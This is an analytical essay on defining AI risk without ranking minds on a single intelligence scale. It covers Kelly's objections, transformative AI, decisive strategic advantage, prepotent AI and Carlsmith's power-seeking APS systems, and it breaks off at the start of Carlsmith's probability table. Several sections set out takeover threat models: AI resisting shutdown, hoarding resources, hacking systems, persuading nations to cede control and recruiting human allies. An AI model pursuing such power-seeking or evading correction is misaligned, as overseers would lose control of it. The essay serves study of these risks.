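# Arguments for AI risk that do without the word "superintelligence"

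## The objection that intelligence is not a single scale

Arguments for AI risk hold that artificial intelligence could harm humanity as a whole, in the worst case by permanently taking away its control over the future, which writers on the subject call disempowerment. For a long time, most of these arguments relied on the idea of superintelligence, a machine far smarter than any person. Critics answer that "smarter" has no clear meaning when comparing things as different as a person and a computer program, so a warning about smarter-than-human machines doesn't refer to anything definite. Many people who worry about AI have since described the danger in terms of AI's effects on the world, power, huge numbers of machine workers, how long a task an AI can finish alone, or specific abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Critics meant several things by their objection, and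 whether these restatements answer it depends on which of them is considered.

### Bostrom's definition and the line of minds

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, the machine could design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines a superintelligence as a mind that does far better than humans at intellectual work in "virtually all domains of interest". The argument that such a system would be dangerous also assumes that it would have reason to gather resources and to stop people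 from changing it or switching it off, almost whatever its goals were.

Bostrom's definition compares a machine with humans domain by domain and requires a large lead in nearly all of them, so it doesn't rely on a single scale. Elsewhere, though, he wrote as if minds sat along a line. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote a passage in which AI starts far below a "human baseline" of general ability, reaches it, later matches the combined capability of all humanity, and finally pulls away into "strong superintelligence". The chart that critics seized on also shows a single line, with a small animal near the bottom, a genius further up and open space beyond.

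Bostrom himself had doubts about measuring intelligence with a single number. Productivity Readers (2020), a blog that summarizes his sixth chapter, reports his remark that an AI with an IQ of 6,455 might just be a bundle of special-purpose tricks for answering test questions. The three kinds of superintelligence he described also don't fall on a single scale. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* lists them as a mind like ours but much faster, a well-organized mass of smaller minds, and a mind that can do intellectual work humans in practice cannot.

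On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) that the order applies the name to anything US law already defines as AI, even if it is no better than a human at anything.

### Kelly's five counter-claims

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, wrote the best-known attack on the line of minds. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) he picked out five assumptions behind the fear of an AI takeover and set five "heresies" against them:

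1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing.
2. Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI minds will not be either.
3. Cost will limit any attempt to reproduce human thinking in another material.
4. No dimension of intelligence goes on forever.
5. Progress needs other things besides intelligence.

Kelly objects mainly to ranking intelligence at all, which he compares to the old ladder of nature, with fish below mammals and mammals below us. Biology doesn't support that ladder, since every species alive today has the same three billion years of successful reproduction behind it. No measure exists that could rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator far outperforms people at arithmetic. If intelligence is not a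 single scale, there is no single human level for a machine to exceed.

Kelly makes a separate claim that no one mind will be best at everything, based on the engineer's maxim that you can't optimize every dimension at once and have to make trade-offs. He compares a do-everything mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many jobs passably but each one worse than a proper tool. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, he observes, machines as a class are faster and stronger than people, but no one machine beats an average person at everything that person does. Someone could agree that intelligence has many dimensions and still reject this claim, because it is a prediction about what engineers can build.

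In theory, any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, given unlimited memory and time. Real computers have limited amounts of both, so Kelly expects that a truly humanlike mind would have to run on something like human tissue. If he is right, minds in silicon will think differently from us, which he regards as their chief asset, but they would not necessarily be weaker.

Kelly also rejects the belief that intelligence has no upper limit. Temperature and speed are finite, so he expects reason to be finite too, and he asks why the limit couldn't be at our level or just above it. That's a fair question, but he has no evidence that the limit is close. The maximum possible speed is far beyond the fastest runner's, and a similarly distant limit on intelligence would not be reassuring.

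He also looked for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, meaning that its power doubled at some regular interval, and found none. The resources going into AI grew exponentially, but performance did not on any measure he knew of. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of exponential technology, told him that each new level of ability takes exponentially more computation and complexity, so the levels arrive one at a time. His objection was that no measurement showed regular doubling, and researchers have since proposed one that does, the length of task an AI can complete.

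Kelly's objection to "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of thinking holds progress back, would stand even if all the others failed. Nobody will discover how cells age just by reading every existing paper and thinking about it. Someone has to run experiments, and these can go no faster than the cell's metabolism allows. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulation helps only so far, because a simulation runs faster than its subject by leaving something out, and checking what it left out takes calendar time. The objection is persuasive about biology but much less so about mathematics or software, where a machine can test its ideas without waiting for anything to grow. It also applies mostly to the speed of progress, and Kelly himself grants that AI would significantly accelerate discovery.

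His conclusion is milder than his title suggests. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI above zero and compares it to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but should not govern policy on everything else. He supports work on friendly AI. He even predicts hundreds of new kinds of artificial mind that exceed ours in many dimensions, and it seems to matter a good deal which dimensions those are.

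### Profiles and dominance

It is possible to give up the line and still compare minds. In place of one score, write down how well a mind does at each of many kinds of task, and call the list its capability profile. One profile *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. In symbols, if minds A and B score aᵢ and bᵢ on task i, then A dominates B when aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i and aᵢ > bᵢ for some i. Here are three invented minds, marked out of ten:

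| | Writing software | Persuading people | Planning experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Mind B | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Mind C | 9 | 9 | 6 |

A writes better software than B, B is more persuasive than A, and the table doesn't settle which of them is smarter. Combining the scores into a single number requires choosing weights, and the ranking of A and B depends on that choice. If software counts for half the total and the other tasks for a quarter each, A leads B by 6.5 to 5.25. If persuasion counts for half instead, B leads by 6.25 to 5. These results illustrate Kelly's point. But C dominates both A and B, so it ranks first under any weights that count every task. "Smarter" therefore has a definite meaning when C is compared with either of them, though not when A is compared with B. Mathematicians call an arrangement like this, where some pairs have a ranking and others don't,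 a partial order.

The computer scientist Ed Felten argued that "smarter than humans" still has a meaning if intelligence has many dimensions. He made the argument in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, using baseball as his example. Playing center field takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and powerful hitting, among other skills. Every major-league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, and is therefore a better center fielder than he is, however the skills are weighted. Felten had no fixed opinion on whether intelligence has one dimension or many. He added that a superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's heresies were true, because it would have to outperform humans but would not have to be humanlike or unlimited. He expected machines to overtake humans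 gradually, in one dimension after another, rather than at a single moment.

A reader who commented on the post identified a weakness in its argument. We know which skills a center fielder needs and can measure them fairly objectively, but we may not understand the components of intelligence as well.

Dominance also becomes harder to achieve as the number of tasks grows. Suppose each task were an independent coin toss between two minds. The chance that one of them wins all n tosses is 2 × (½)ⁿ, which is one in four for three tasks and about one in 500 for ten. Real abilities tend to go together, which raises the chance of dominance, though how strongly they do so is a separate statistical question. Still, the calculation helps explain why Kelly would doubt that one machine could win at everything people can do.

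### Which tasks matter

The obvious response is to compare fewer skills. A blogger who writes as Kaura does this in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, an essay hosted on gwern.net that replies to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel. Kaura counts only the skills that go into predicting and influencing the actual world, and asks whether a machine could have more of that power than humans do collectively. If C's score for planning experiments in the table were cut to 2, C would no longer dominate either rival. But it would still equal or beat both at software and persuasion, and if those are the skills by which one party gets its way over another, C's weakness at planning experiments would do little to protect A and B.

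With this shorter list, Kaura can concede that no mind is infinite, that improvement need not be exponential, that brains may always be the most efficient device for thinking like a human, and that no mind is completely general. None of this would stop a machine from outdoing people at the things that determine who controls what. One of Kaura's examples is the tardigrade, a microscopic animal that may survive catastrophes that would wipe us out. People can still clear the tardigrades from a square kilometer if they want to.

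Hoel's objection is the more serious one, because it would rule out a large lead even on a short list of abilities. He starts from the "no free lunch" theorems of computer science, which show that no search algorithm does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so an algorithm that does better on some must do worse on others. Hoel extends this to minds, arguing that abilities are like sliders with hidden links between them, so that raising attention may lower memory. Savants, who have one extraordinary gift and severe difficulties elsewhere, illustrate an extreme setting. He concludes that a generalist will lose to specialists.

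Kaura answers that in most people mental abilities rise and fall together, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that gaining one ability means losing another, and that some savants function very well in general. Even if the trade-offs are real, a human brain has to run on little energy, stay cool, fit through a birth canal and compete socially within a small group. An artificial system could give up all of that in exchange for skill at the tasks that matter. People relying on specialist systems would have to know which ones to build to counter a plan they might not understand, and a strong generalist would make better use of the specialists' output than people would.

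The strongest reply to the objection is that a mind only has to do well on the problems it actually encounters. The no-free-lunch theorems average performance over every conceivable problem, but minds encounter only a tiny and fairly orderly share of them. One mind can be much better than another on that share, as humans are much better than squirrels at most of what humans care about. The level at which trade-offs between abilities become significant is an empirical question, and no theorem places it at the human level.

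The essay has weaknesses too. Kaura admits that we don't know very well which skills give an agent control over the world, so the short list is partly guesswork. Kaura also sets aside the material side of the problem, assuming that the AI gets the resources it needs through "some unspecified general villainy". The phrase is candid, but the assumption skips the step that the charge of thinkism is about.

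Even the most alarmed writers now define superintelligence by tasks, so they can keep the word without assuming that intelligence is a single scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence would kill us all. They define it as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and almost every kind of steering of events. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 1*, begins with chess, where machines are already superhuman, and then discusses what happens when they become superhuman at scientific discovery, technological development, social manipulation or strategic planning.

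### The critique in 2026

Critics have sharpened the objection since 2017. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to use information to reach a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. To turn that into a number, someone would have to sort all the tasks into types, weight the types, measure performance on each and combine the results. If one scheme gives 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different number, and no fact about minds makes either one right. The comparison between A and B in the table has this problem.

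It doesn't affect C's lead over both, since C wins under every weighting. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also deny that there is any natural way to divide up the tasks, which does affect dominance, because a lead on one task can disappear when that task is split finely enough. For example, C's 9 for persuasion might combine brilliance on paper with hopelessness in a face-to-face argument. Anyone who argues from a list of tasks therefore needs to explain why the tasks are divided that way.

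They expect this kind of unevenness from AI and call it "strange intelligence", a mix of superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within one domain. A program that reliably identifies objects in photographs under a huge range of conditions may still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that a bizarre mistake does not show that a system lacks broad ability, any more than falling for optical illusions shows that humans lack it. Nor does a high IQ score show that a system has it. They think people will probably stay ahead at some things for as long as brains and computers have different architectures, so they doubt that a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is the most likely outcome.

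This objection offers little reassurance, because an AI could fail at tasks a child finds easy and still be the best in the world at the few that Kaura worries about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that people who expect a humanlike AI to arrive first, as a sign that superintelligence is near, might be caught off guard. Their critique is a bigger problem for Good's intelligence explosion, because intelligence can't grow exponentially if minds can't be ordered from less to more intelligent.

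The psychologist Joel Michell raised a different difficulty in 1997, and *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) applies it against the AI industry. For an attribute to be a quantity, its instances must have an order and must also add up, so that one amount consists of other amounts, as two meters consist of one meter and another meter. Length and mass meet both conditions, but nationality does not. Whether intelligence meets them is a scientific question that building a test with numerical scores does not settle, and Michell charged that psychologists had skipped it.

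An IQ score measures a person's distance from the average of a reference group, which is set at 100. The scale has no zero, and nobody has given a meaning to the claim that a person with 140 is twice as intelligent as a person with 70. Brock compares it to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which one scratches which. On that scale, corundum is one step above topaz and about twice as hard, while diamond is one step above corundum and about four times as hard. People in AI nevertheless talk about intelligence as an amount. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a forecaster of rapid AI progress, described successive models as a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a smart high schooler, and extended the line from there. Both claims hold only if equal steps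 on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence.

Brock is right, I​ think it fair to say, that nobody has earned the phrase "ten times smarter".

The case for danger does not need that phrase, however. Dominance requires only that one mind do better than another on each task, by any margin. Similarly, the Mohs scale tells us that diamond will scratch topaz, even if we don't know how much harder diamond is.

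Anyone who restates the danger without the word "superintelligence" therefore has to show that the argument works without ranking minds on one scale, that it still concludes AI could disempower humanity rather than something milder and easier to defend, and that no other premise assumes a single scale. The last problem is easy to miss. Kaura is careful to count only the relevant skills, but still describes an AI that modifies itself to become "more intelligent" and so gets better at making itself more intelligent. That description needs either a single scale of intelligence or a list of the particular skills that improve.

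## Transformative AI: defining the danger by its effects

One way to avoid ranking minds is to define advanced AI by how much it changes the world. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky (2016) defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. He deliberately left open whether such a system would be conscious or even have most human abilities.

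### Why Karnofsky wanted a broader term

Since the rough definition leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, without their help, in developing a technology that causes such a transition. It could do the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages, for about what it would cost to hire people. Or AI-based surveillance, weapons or something similar could become the main cause of the transition.

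He compared his term with Bostrom's "superintelligence", with "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can) and with "high-level machine intelligence" (a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person). He thought a system that met any of these descriptions would probably be transformative, but a transformative system might meet none of them. For example, an AI might read the scientific literature, come up with hypotheses and design experiments to test them, yet be hopeless at everything else. It would be transformative if it sped up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, but anyone watching for a human-level machine would miss it.

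Karnofsky wanted to include such cases because their risks could differ from those of superintelligence and still be serious. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, partly because he saw many paths to it, some of which didn't require copying most of what a brain does. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly argues that terms like "human-level" direct most of the concern toward humanlike or very general systems, and proposes levels of transformativeness instead.

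Open Philanthropy later explained that most people who encountered the definition underestimated the change it requires, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. On six measures of human well-being and empowerment, the change that followed the first industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death, the two world wars or the "second industrial revolution" (the era of electricity).

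### Growth and automated science

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, quantified the comparison. She explained in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on forecasting transformative artificial intelligence* that growth was roughly 0.1% a year before the industrial revolution and roughly 1% after it, so she counted AI as transformative if it could make the economy grow ten times faster. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she described this as an economy that doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

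An economy growing at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, which is about 23 years at 3% growth and about 2.6 years at 30%. In the time the slower economy takes to double, the faster one becomes more than 400 times as large.

Economists who study this possibility call it explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) counts growth as explosive if world output in a year exceeds 130% of its previous peak. Using the peak as the baseline excludes recoveries, such as an economy that halves in a war and then returns to its former size. The paper puts the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. It warns against confidence in any such figure, because these estimates apply economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has seen them work.

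Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, concentrated on the scientific route. He imagined a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, which could be one system or many that together do everything people now do to advance science and technology. He chose the term partly to escape the "baggage" of arguments about AGI. Human minds are scarce and their number grows slowly, which limits how fast new ideas arrive. PASTA would remove that limit because some of its ideas would be ways to make more PASTA, which would then have more ideas. This loop works even if the systems are only as good as people at making more of themselves. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the claim that they become "more intelligent", which was the weakness in Kaura's account of self-improvement.

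The word "everything" is essential here, though. If clinical trials made up half the work on a new drug and AI did the other half instantly, the drug would still take half as long to develop as before. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century*, Karnofsky accepted that a small gap in what AI can automate could greatly reduce its impact, and that even complete automation might have to wait for real-world experiments. This is Kelly's objection to thinkism, and it still applies when AI is defined by its effects.

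### What the definition gains and what it costs

The scalar critique doesn't apply to this definition, because we can measure economic growth without settling what intelligence is. Even if the critique is entirely right, a machine that couldn't tie a shoelace or recognize a strawberry would still be transformative if it made the world economy grow ten times faster.

A single scale remains, but it measures output. Gross domestic product (GDP) adds haircuts to steel using market prices as weights, and Karnofsky's test of half the world's wages weighs tasks by what employers pay for them. These weights are at least public, but they reflect human valuations, which is why the economist Anton Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, responded to a paper on explosive growth by asking "growth in what?" Economists designed GDP around human beings, and it's not obvious what the figure would mean in an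 economy where machines mostly built things for other machines.

A bigger drawback is that growth statistics can confirm a transformation only after it has begun. Open Philanthropy suggested that the effects of the industrial revolution may already have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, although most came later. If AI follows the same pattern, the statistics could look ordinary until it is too late to change course.

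Safety testers also cannot test for the rough definition, because no exam measures whether a program is as important as the steam engine. When Filan raised the problem, Cotra conceded that the definition was not concrete and said that she and her colleagues had more specific systems in mind when they planned. To forecast a date, she used as a stand-in a single model roughly comparable to a remote human worker, and estimated the computing power needed to train it based on the computing power of the human brain. She allowed that the model could be superhuman at some tasks and have gaps elsewhere, but she also described it as perhaps "somewhat less overall capable" than a person. Her forecast therefore relied on the comparison with humans that the definition had left out.

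The most serious weakness of this definition, for an argument about danger, is that transformation doesn't imply loss of control. Electricity changed almost everything people do, but people stayed in control. Electricity may not meet Open Philanthropy's standard for transformative technology, but the first industrial revolution, which sets that standard, didn't disempower humanity either. It gave some people a great deal of power over others, but people still held that power.

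The argument that transformative AI would disempower people needs a further premise, that the systems bringing the change will pursue goals people did not intend and that people will be unable to stop or correct them. Karnofsky argued for the first part, about unintended goals, in his essay on PASTA. Developers train modern AI by trial and error and know little about what goes on inside it. For example, a system might be rewarded whenever its work happened to give it control of more electric power. It might then come to pursue electric power for its own sake, without anyone noticing that its goal was not the intended one until it was very capable.

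For the second half, he suggested that such systems might "outsmart and/or outnumber" humans, hack critical systems or develop better weapons. The scalar critique still applies to "outsmart", but not to "outnumber". Other writers use a separate term, "prepotent AI", for AI that by definition cannot be stopped. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may be transformative but expect it to remain a normal technology under human control.

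### A forecast of under 1%

Someone can also accept the target but doubt that AI will reach it soon. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) takes this position. It was an entry to an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders added that the AI must already be at work on a large scale, and they set the cost at $25 an hour, including a robot body where the job requires one. Under their definition, an AI that wrote best-selling novels and advised governments would not count if it cost too much to run.

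They listed ten things that must all happen and estimated the chance of each, given that the earlier ones had happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all ten happen.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
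| Cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% |

The first five steps, which are technical, account for most of the reduction, bringing the odds down to about 1%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number. The method fails if a path exists that skips a step, or if the forecaster forgets how much success at one step changes the odds of the next. They believed they had avoided both mistakes. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build power plants much faster than usual and face a higher risk of war.

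Much of their reasoning about the first, second, third and fifth steps is now out of date, though no step is complete by their demanding definition. They cited AI's failure to master driving, walking and radiology after years of investment as evidence that the algorithms lacked something fundamental. In November 2026 Fortune reported that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Radiology has stayed closer to what they expected, with AI helping radiologists more than replacing them.

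"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" raises the concern that machines would need decades of practice, one attempt after another, to learn expert work. If so, AI chemists and lawyers might not be ready until 2073, even with the right algorithms in 2043. Developers now train models for expert work in programming and mathematics in far less time, using enormous amounts of text and many practice attempts in parallel.

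Of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimates, the one for cost has held up worst. They calculated that an AGI needing as much computation as a human brain would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour to run in 2023. The best models now finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day, and they cost far less than that to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were almost certain that if cheap AGI arrived by 2043, it would be because it needed far less computation than a brain, but they thought that unlikely.

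They wrote that 100 gigawatts of new power plants could easily cost $1 trillion, "far beyond any private investment ever made". Van Nieuwerburgh's *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026) projects 183 gigawatts of AI data centers in the United States by 2032, as part of $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032. Much of that may never happen, but five companies alone spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were on course for more than $800 billion in 2026.

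If we assign 90% each to the algorithms, the learning, and the chips and power, assign 80% to the running cost, and leave the other steps unchanged, the product rises from 0.4% to about 13%. I don't treat that as a forecast, but it is above the 10% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought hard to reach. Their remaining steps are still unresolved. On their figures, for instance, AI would need about 40 million new robots a year to do the physical part of a tenth of the world's work.

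Even if the estimate of under 1% were correct, the danger could be greater than 1%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguished disasters in which AI does ordinary work in bulk from those in which it does one extraordinary thing, such as designing a virus that wipes people out. Their estimate covers only the first kind. The cost per hour is irrelevant to the second because the AI has to succeed only once. So transformation is not enough for disempowerment and may not be necessary for it.

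### The economy in late 2026

Measured economic effects are still tiny compared with Cotra's test. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, put spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of US GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's main economic model, he estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because American companies import most of the equipment. Adding the accompanying stock market boom brought the total gain so far to about 0.6%, which an economy growing at 30% a year would add in about eight days.

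Furman's simulation covers spending and share prices but leaves out any productivity gains from AI. He thought signs of these were beginning to appear but called them "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) took a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all, and traced the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. In contrast, Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reported the argument that the gains began in 2025, after years in which companies invested in AI with little result.

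Such a delay would not be unusual. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) described factories laid out around one large engine, with belts running to the machines. Electricity made a different kind of factory possible, but only for owners willing to redesign the old one. If companies have to reorganize around AI in the same way, GDP will lag well behind what the systems can do. By Cotra's test, the AI of late 2026 is not yet transformative, but the growth figures might look much the same if the acceleration were only a few years away.

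## Decisive strategic advantage and power-seeking systems: defining the danger by power

Growth statistics don't measure what people fear most about AI, which is losing control of it. An economy could grow by 30% a year whether or not people were in charge. Several writers have therefore defined the danger as power over others and tried to work out what an AI would need to gain that power.

### Decisive strategic advantage

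The oldest definition of this kind comes from *Superintelligence*, the same book that critics objected to for placing minds on a line. Bostrom defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The holder could be a government, a company or an AI. The definition compares what the parties can do to each other, regardless of how their minds work.

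Power has many dimensions too, and there is no common scale for comparing tanks with television networks. The definition doesn't need one, because it depends only on whether the holder would win a single contest against everybody else.

History has examples of conquest by people who were no smarter than those they conquered. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group, one participant pointed out that Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire and Pizarro the Inca empire, each with a few hundred men against millions. Others objected that the conquests owed much to European diseases and to the many local rebels who joined the invaders. Daniel Kokotajlo, now a well-known AI forecaster, answered that an AI could find local allies as well, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of which was taking the AI's advice.

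Participants in the same discussion also considered how far ahead a small group would have to get. One argued that a team with a budget of a billion dollars wouldn't need to outproduce everyone else if it could overpower the armies or steal what others made. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was doubtful. He replied that if the team became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even at 10,000 times it would account for only a modest fraction of the world's output. He thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to rob the world and get away with it.

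He did see one realistic route to a decisive advantage, which was very fast progress that took most people by surprise. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90% of them. Without such progress, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

A budget of a billion dollars is now too low a starting point. Five companies are on course to spend more than $800 billion on capital projects in 2026, an average of over $160 billion each. A company spending that much would need to become about 60 times more productive to match that imaginary team, rather than 10,000 times. It would also be much more conspicuous to any government that wanted to seize it.

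Whether a lead is decisive depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology capable of conquering the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. An AI that wiped out humanity and was itself destroyed in the process wouldn't have dominated anyone, so it would fall outside Bostrom's definition.

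*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) proposed the weaker idea of a *major strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, to include such cases. An AI that acted too early and killed hundreds of millions of people would have had this advantage even if it then lost. A major strategic advantage is easier to reach, but showing that an AI could reach it establishes less, because humanity could recover from such a disaster and keep control of its future.

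### Prepotent AI

The last section left transformative AI with a gap: a technology can change everything while people stay in control. Two computer scientists closed that gap by definition. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI system or technology *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

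1. The change is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
2. No group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if all of them suddenly agreed that they should. Merely altering its course doesn't count as stopping it.

The first condition is roughly Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, so prepotent AI is transformative AI that people can't stop. Electricity fails the second condition because everyone could in principle agree to shut down the power stations. The "system" may be many programs built by rival developers, and it may become prepotent only after years of ordinary use.

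Critch and Krueger deliberately avoid the concept of superintelligence. They accept that a superintelligence could probably be built and would plausibly be enough to threaten human survival, but the definition includes more abilities than an AI would need to pose that threat. They also think Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable depends on treating AI as something close to a rational agent with goals, and they prefer to assume less. They suggest starting from "minimum viable existential risks", which are specific sets of abilities that might each make an AI prepotent.

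One of these is technological autonomy, the ability to do better at research and engineering than the combined efforts of the world's top scientists, engineers and industry professionals. An AI with this ability might build other prepotent systems. It might also expand its own industry across the planet, leaving us as unable to resist as other animals are when people build on their land. Another is social acumen, the ability to talk nations into giving up control of their resources, suddenly or gradually. As evidence that words can do so much damage, Critch and Krueger cite the part Hitler's speeches played in bringing about the Holocaust.

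The remaining ability is replication speed. An AI that copied itself and consumed the Earth's resources faster than civilization could react would be prepotent, even if it did badly at everything else. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus that kills a large organism. The virus only has to get past the immune system, and it isn't more intelligent than its host in any natural sense.

The virus defeats its victim without ranking above it on any scale of minds, so it is a hard case for anyone who thinks the scalar critique removes the danger. Technological autonomy is a much more demanding requirement, so the word "minimum" suits it less well than it suits the virus. It would mean outdoing all the world's scientists and engineers together, which would take a huge range of skills and sounds a lot like Karnofsky's PASTA.

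Critch and Krueger also need to explain why a change that people can't stop would kill them. People can live only within narrow limits of temperature, air pressure, radiation, oxygen, water and food, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. A large, unstoppable change to the planet could push conditions outside those limits in many ways. A prepotent AI picked at random would probably make the Earth uninhabitable for people, as most planets are.

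Developers will try to build systems that keep people alive rather than pick one at random. Critch and Krueger acknowledge that the odds depend on how hard developers try and how well they coordinate, but leave open how much care would be enough. They also reserve the label "misaligned" for prepotent AI that humanity can't survive, so the label wouldn't cover an AI that kept us all comfortably in zoos, even though we would have lost control of our future.

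### Carlsmith's three properties

The most detailed argument from power is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith points out that any AI that disempowered humanity would be transformative, but that this describes the result he is trying to forecast, not its cause. He instead describes a type of system that might bring the result about, which he calls an APS system because it is advanced, planning and strategically aware.

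Joseph Carlsmith defines a system as having *advanced capabilities* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done very well, give significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems working together can qualify.

A system does *agentic planning* if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The Go program AlphaGo does this, unlike a thermostat. A chatbot that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to achieve some objective of its own.

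A system has *strategic awareness* if its model of the world includes power. It could predict, about as well as a person, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off, and it would use those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

None of this requires a single scale, because the first property compares an AI with the best humans separately on each task. If an AI is better than every human hacker, nobody has to decide how hacking skill compares with persuasion skill, and its ability to write poetry doesn't matter. Carlsmith says that an APS system need not beat humans in every strategically important area, and calls this an important difference from Bostrom's superintelligence.

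He sometimes writes about agents "more intelligent" than humans, and he answers the critics in a footnote. He applies Felten's baseball argument to houses, which differ in many ways, though a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. Readers who are still unconvinced can replace "intelligent" with a list of abilities such as planning, learning and communicating, which changes very little in his argument.

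Like Bostrom, Carlsmith thinks such systems would tend to seek power because it helps with almost any objective. An AI could want more money and computers, or want to stop people from switching it off, without hating anyone. He contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't actively resist the cleanup.

His argument also doesn't assume an intelligence explosion, extremely rapid progress or one AI that rules the world, though people often associate these with AI risk. Many systems could push humans aside while competing with each other. He notes that chimpanzees are at our mercy even though no single person or institution rules the planet.

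### The six premises

Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. Like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, he estimates the chance of each step given the earlier ones and multiplies the results.

| By 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
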